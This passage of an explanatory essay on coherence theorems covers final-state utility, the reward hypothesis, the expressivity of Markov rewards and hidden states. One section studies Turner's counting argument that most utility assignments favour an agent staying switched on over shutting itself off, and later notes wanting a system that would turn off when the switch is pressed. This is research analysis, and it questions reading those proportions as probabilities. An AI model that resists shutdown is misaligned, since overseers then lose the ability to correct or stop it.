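| Stay if in the kitchen, otherwise go to the study | The kitchen and the study are equal, and at least as good as the hall |
| Always stay put | All three rooms are equal |

The robot that stays put ends in the kitchen when it could have reached the study, and in the study when it could have reached the kitchen. The same is true of every other pair of rooms, so its policy is optimal only if every room has the same value. The second robot is inconsistent about the kitchen and the study, but its policy is still optimal for some values that are not all equal, such as 1 for each of those rooms and 0 for the hall.

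This argument needs no bookmaker and no trades, which Wentworth and Lorell count as an advantage. The common objection that nobody will bother to pump an AI system for money therefore doesn't apply to it. The theorem also holds for nearly optimal policies. For example, if the robot that stays put always gets within 0.1 of the best possible value, the values of the three rooms differ by at most 0.1.

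But the theorem involves no penalty that the robot would have to care about, since staying put wastes nothing and breaks nothing. We learn only that the robot isn't trying to reach any particular room. Even to learn that, we need to know what it would do from every starting point, because someone who watched it spend one day in the kitchen might think it prefers the kitchen.

### Rewards along the way

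The result depends on the rewards being zero before the end. Suppose a robot makes two moves, and ending in the kitchen is worth 1 while ending anywhere else is worth 0. If the robot also gets a reward of 2 for each step on which it stays where it is, then starting in the hall, it gets 4 by staying put and at most 3 by any route that ends in the kitchen. Staying put is now optimal, even though the final states have different values. We can make any policy optimal by rewarding what it does heavily enough, so the theorem excludes no policy when rewards at every step are unrestricted. This is Shah's construction applied to each step.

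Wentworth and Lorell compare the limits coherence places on an agent to the limits physics places on an electric field. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, so no field can be ruled out. But only some fields are possible in regions without charges. Similarly, they think coherence limits what an agent does at times and places far from the things it values. These limits still apply if there are a few rewards along the way, as long as there are long stretches without any.

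One reader pointed out that the theorem also excludes nothing when the agent always starts in the same state and no two routes lead to the same state. Whatever the agent does, we can then say it wanted to end up where it did, because no other route leads there.

Another reader described a building with a front door and a side door, either of which gives access to prize rooms A and B. An agent that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door must value the rooms equally. But if the final state also records which door the agent used, there are four final states instead of two. The agent's policy is then optimal if we assign utility 3 to the two states it reaches (A by the front door and B by the side door) and 0 to the others. A state that includes its whole past is equivalent to a history, so different routes never lead to the same state.

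An example gives a fairly practical way to tell preferences over final states from preferences over whole histories. One participant imagined an agent that cares what a ledger of past events contains on 1 January 2050. Its preference concerns the final state if it could do as it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger, but the whole history if nobody could ever alter the ledger.

### Where the conclusion comes from

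A commenter accepted the proof but thought it made an old problem more visible. If we restrict what utility can depend on, the remaining utility maximisers look dangerous, but no coherence theorem shows that a superintelligent system would be one of them. The commenter also objected that the theorem assumes values on outcomes, when the hard part of a coherence theorem is usually deriving them from preferences.

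One author replied that he used to answer the first point by arguing that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently. He now prefers the conditional claim that if a system is to have a large effect on distant parts of the world, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans, it must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those parts.

Long-term planning is a better premise than intelligence alone, because we can check whether a system makes long-term plans. But we still can't infer from it what the system's utility function is like. A commenter answered that a system can have preferences about the future without trying to maximize some resource. A robot that ranks a clean flat above a dirty one satisfies the theorem, whatever else it is indifferent to.

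### How many utility functions favour staying switched on

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, studied a related question by counting the ways to assign utilities to outcomes. Suppose our robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then choose one of the three rooms, which gives four possible final states. We can assign any four different utilities to these states in 24 ways. The highest utility goes to "off" in 6 of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18, so staying on is the better choice in three quarters of the assignments.

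Turner calls the full set of reassignments an orbit. His general condition is that the results available through one option include a relabelled copy of the results available through the other. In the example, swapping the labels "off" and "kitchen" turns the only result of switching off into one of the results of staying on. When the condition holds, at least half of the reassignments in every orbit, excluding ties, favour the option with more results, and extra copies raise that proportion.

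Having more possible outcomes isn't enough to make staying on better under most utility assignments, because the agent must also be able to choose among them. Suppose that if a robot stays on, a coin toss sends it to the kitchen or the hall. The three outcomes are then the kitchen, the hall and being switched off, and there are six ways to assign three different utilities to them. Staying on is better in four of the six if the utilities are 0, 0.1 and 1, but in only two if they are 0, 0.9 and 1.

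Coherent preferences over lotteries correspond to utility functions, so the proportions are the same for both. Turner concludes that where his condition holds, an agent's coherence is some evidence that it will stay switched on and keep its options open.

The effect disappears if the outcomes are complete records of the agent's actions and observations. In the formal model, a robot that has switched itself off still selects actions, but these have no effect and the robot observes nothing. With three possible actions on the second step, three records begin with switching off and three begin with staying on. Any six different numbers can be assigned to these records in 720 ways, and in exactly half of them the highest number goes to a record that begins with switching off. Coherence over such records therefore gives no reason to expect either choice. If the records contained only observations,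 the three that begin with switching off would be identical, and staying on would again be better in three quarters of the arrangements.

So the proportion depends on which differences between histories we allow the agent to care about. It also isn't the probability that a real system will resist being switched off. To treat it as one, we would need a reason to think each assignment is equally likely, but developers don't choose assignments at random. An owner who trains a robot to switch itself off at night is trying to produce one of the 6 assignments rather than one of the 18.

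### From histories to rewards

Designers in reinforcement learning usually specify a reward at each step instead of a utility for each history. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences the hypothesis holds for. Their outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. If an agent's preferences among lotteries over these histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, but these utilities are not yet a reward function in the usual sense.

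Suppose someone eats either an omelette or porridge on each of two days and likes variety. Eating one of each, in either order, has utility 1. Eating the same dish twice has utility 0, and so does the first day's breakfast alone. These preferences satisfy all four axioms. If the reward for a step is whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far, porridge on the second day earns 1 after an omelette and 0 after porridge. An agent may have to remember its whole history to calculate such rewards, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

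To get Markov rewards, we need another axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose memorylessness, which requires an agent's preferences between lotteries over futures to depend only on its current state, not on how it got there. Someone who likes variety violates this axiom if the state doesn't record yesterday's breakfast, because having had porridge yesterday reverses their ranking of porridge and omelettes today.

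Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find the axiom reasonable when the current state contains all the information relevant to predicting the future. But preferences can also depend on past events that such a state leaves out. For example, what someone ate yesterday may affect what they want today, even if the fridge holds the same food either way.

Bowling and colleagues' axiom is called temporal γ-indifference. Let tA be the lottery that begins with step t and continues with A. For each step t there must be a number γ, between 0 and 1, such that for any A and B the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

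- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise

This means putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ. For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, t has a reward of 1, and γ is 0.5. Then tA is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and tB is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. The first gamble is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 = 16/3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 16/3.

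To derive the rewards, let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. The agent's indifference then gives

u(tA) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

We call u(t) the reward for step t and write it as r(t). Applying the formula repeatedly to a three-step history gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃, a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, any utility function of this form satisfies the axiom.

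The new axiom greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to specify a utility function. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, histories of ten steps. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone allow a separate utility for each history. If the new axiom also holds, four rewards and four discounts determine all of these utilities.

### Stronger and weaker conditions

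Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider two stronger axioms. Together with Bowling and colleagues' axiom, these form a series in which each axiom allows fewer preferences than the one before it.

| Added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number |
| Memorylessness | Reward for the first step, plus a positive multiple of the utility of the rest |
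| Temporal γ-indifference, with γ above 0 | The same, but the multiple can't be more than 1 |
| Additivity | The plain sum of the rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | A value for the end state minus a value for the starting state |

Suppose a traveller can take the train or the bus into the city, and then visit a museum or a park. Considered separately, the train is worth 1 and the bus 0, while the museum is worth 3 and the park 2. But the train is so tiring that it reduces the afternoon's value to a tenth. The train and the museum are then worth 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and the bus and the park are worth 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The traveller prefers the second trip, although each part of the first is better by itself. These preferences satisfy memorylessness, because the museum is better than the park after either journey, but they violate additivity, which requires the agent to evaluate each part of a history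 independently of the others.

Additivity is the same as temporal γ-indifference with γ equal to 1 at every step. Suppose someone has an even chance of a holiday or a visit to the dentist, and one of the two must come after an hour's wait. Additivity means they don't care which one is delayed.

Under path-obliviousness, all routes between the same two states are equally good. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this suits chess and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not diving or figure skating. Wentworth and Lorell's model assumes that only the final state has value, and path-obliviousness makes that assumption an explicit condition on preferences. Anyone who predicts that an AI system will care about world-states rather than histories can therefore name the axiom they expect it to satisfy. Ngo's traveller, who enjoys the train journeys for their own sake, violates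 path-obliviousness but none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Rewards also have a fixed zero point, which ordinary utilities lack. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is the only change that never affects the agent's preferences. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would make longer histories better relative to shorter ones, so a robot that had preferred to finish quickly might now prefer to take longer.

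Some goals violate independence for reasons unrelated to time. Suppose a taxi company wants to make as many trips as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A gives 10 trips for 10 units, plan B gives 20 trips for 14 units, and plan C gives no trips for 6 units. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But an even chance of A or C averages 5 trips for 8 units, while an even chance of B or C averages 10 trips for 10 units. Both gambles are within the limit, so the company prefers the one with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity.

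Bowling and colleagues also discuss agents that dislike variation in their total reward. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better if the penalty per unit of variance is more than 2, so the best action depends on the past. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their new axiom and suggest adding the earlier reward to the state. That would make the right action optimal in this example, but penalties on variance can also violate independence, which adding memory to the state does not fix.

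### The same button in both rooms

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which rewards fail even when there is no uncertainty. In its example, a designer, Alice, decides which policies are acceptable, and a learner, Bob, maximises reward. Alice has to find a Markov reward that makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one.

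Suppose Bob moves between a left room and a right room. Each has a red button and a blue button, and pressing either takes him to the other room. Alice wants him to press the same colour in both rooms and doesn't mind which. (Abel and colleagues ask for a different action in each state, but the argument is the same.) Let the rewards be a for red and b for blue in the left room, and c for red and d for blue in the right room.

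| Policy | Reward for one round trip | Acceptable to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Red in both rooms | a + c | Yes |
| Blue in both rooms | b + d | Yes |
| Red on the left, blue on the right | a + d | No |
| Blue on the left, red on the right | b + c | No |

The two acceptable policies have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their combined reward would be higher. So no choice of a, b, c and d works. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row.

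Alice could get Bob to press red in both rooms by rewarding red, but she can't use rewards to tell him that either colour is fine as long as he presses the same one in both rooms. Her preference violates temporal γ-indifference, under which a discount can shrink or remove the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. For Alice, red in the right room is better than blue if Bob pressed red in the left room, and worse if he pressed blue there.

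Alice can solve this by making the last button Bob pressed part of the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever he presses the same colour as before. The preference hasn't changed, but each step now contains the part of the past that the reward depends on. As with the two doors and the prize rooms, the answer depends on what the modeller includes in a state.

Such failures also occurred when Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them, so Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will be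 in.

In another of their examples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches, but two policies that differ only in that state produce the same history and rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good. That is a substantial assumption for people who want an AI system that *would* turn off if they pressed the switch, even if nobody ever presses it.

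### Hidden states

Another stated limit of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is that it involves no uncertainty. Adding some randomness to the transitions would be easy, but the proof fails if the agent can be unsure of the current state.

Suppose the robot is looking for a key that is in the study with probability 0.7 and in the kitchen otherwise. It has time to search only one room, so it sensibly searches the study. It ends up with the key if the key is there and without it if the key is in the kitchen, and in either case searching the kitchen would have had the opposite result. By the theorem's reasoning, we would conclude that the robot doesn't care about the key, when in fact it wants the key but doesn't know where it is.

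Hidden states also give the robot new reasons to act. It might leave a door open to mark a room it has already searched, so the value of an open door depends on what the robot can learn from it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't derive the agent's probabilities along with its values in such cases, though they would like one that does.

Bowling and colleagues handle hidden states by separating the person who has the goal from the agent that pursues it. Suppose the robot's owner can see every state and everything the robot does. If the owner's preferences over those histories satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward for each combination of state and action, even though the robot sees only part of the state. The owner supplies the reward, already discounted, and the robot has to work out how to earn it. The result does not determine what the robot believes about the parts of the state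 it can't see, such as the key.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) treats both the beliefs and the goal as part of the agent. It describes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations give incomplete information about the state. Utility applies to complete histories, including the states the agent never sees. The agent's world-model gives the probability of each observation in each state and of each next state after each action. Together with a policy, the world-model gives a probability for every history. Each policy therefore amounts to a lottery with histories as outcomes, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies.

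This framework can represent a wish that a missing friend is happy, which was a problem for theories based on bets. But it takes the world-model as given, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern took the odds as given, and the model may be wrong. In Levine's example, a drone's map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic while maximising expected utility according to its model. Levine adds that no real agent could calculate exact expectations over so many histories.

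Beliefs can sometimes be worked out from behaviour if the utility is known. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with an agent that chooses between two treatments without knowing whether the patient has a certain gene. Suppose treatment 1 cures every patient with the gene and nobody else. Treatment 2 cures only patients without the gene, and we want to find q, the proportion of them the agent thinks it cures. We tell the agent the probability that the patient has the gene, and vary it until the agent switches treatments. If the switch happens at 1/3, the two treatments must seem equally good to the agent at that probability, so 1/3 = 2/3 × q, and the agent believes that treatment 2 cures half the patients without the gene.

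Richens and Everitt show that repeating this trick recovers an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the utility, for almost all problems of a certain type. This requires that the agent do nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, and that its decision not affect the facts its utility depends on. The second condition excludes most agents that act over time. A follow-up by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that can achieve many different multi-stage goals. An observer can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy alone, and the bound on the error halves when the number of stages quadruples.

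In both results the observer knows the agent's goal. Levine notes that without that knowledge or some other assumption, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a world-model, just as the cook's choices fitted a credence of 0.5 as well as one of 0.9.
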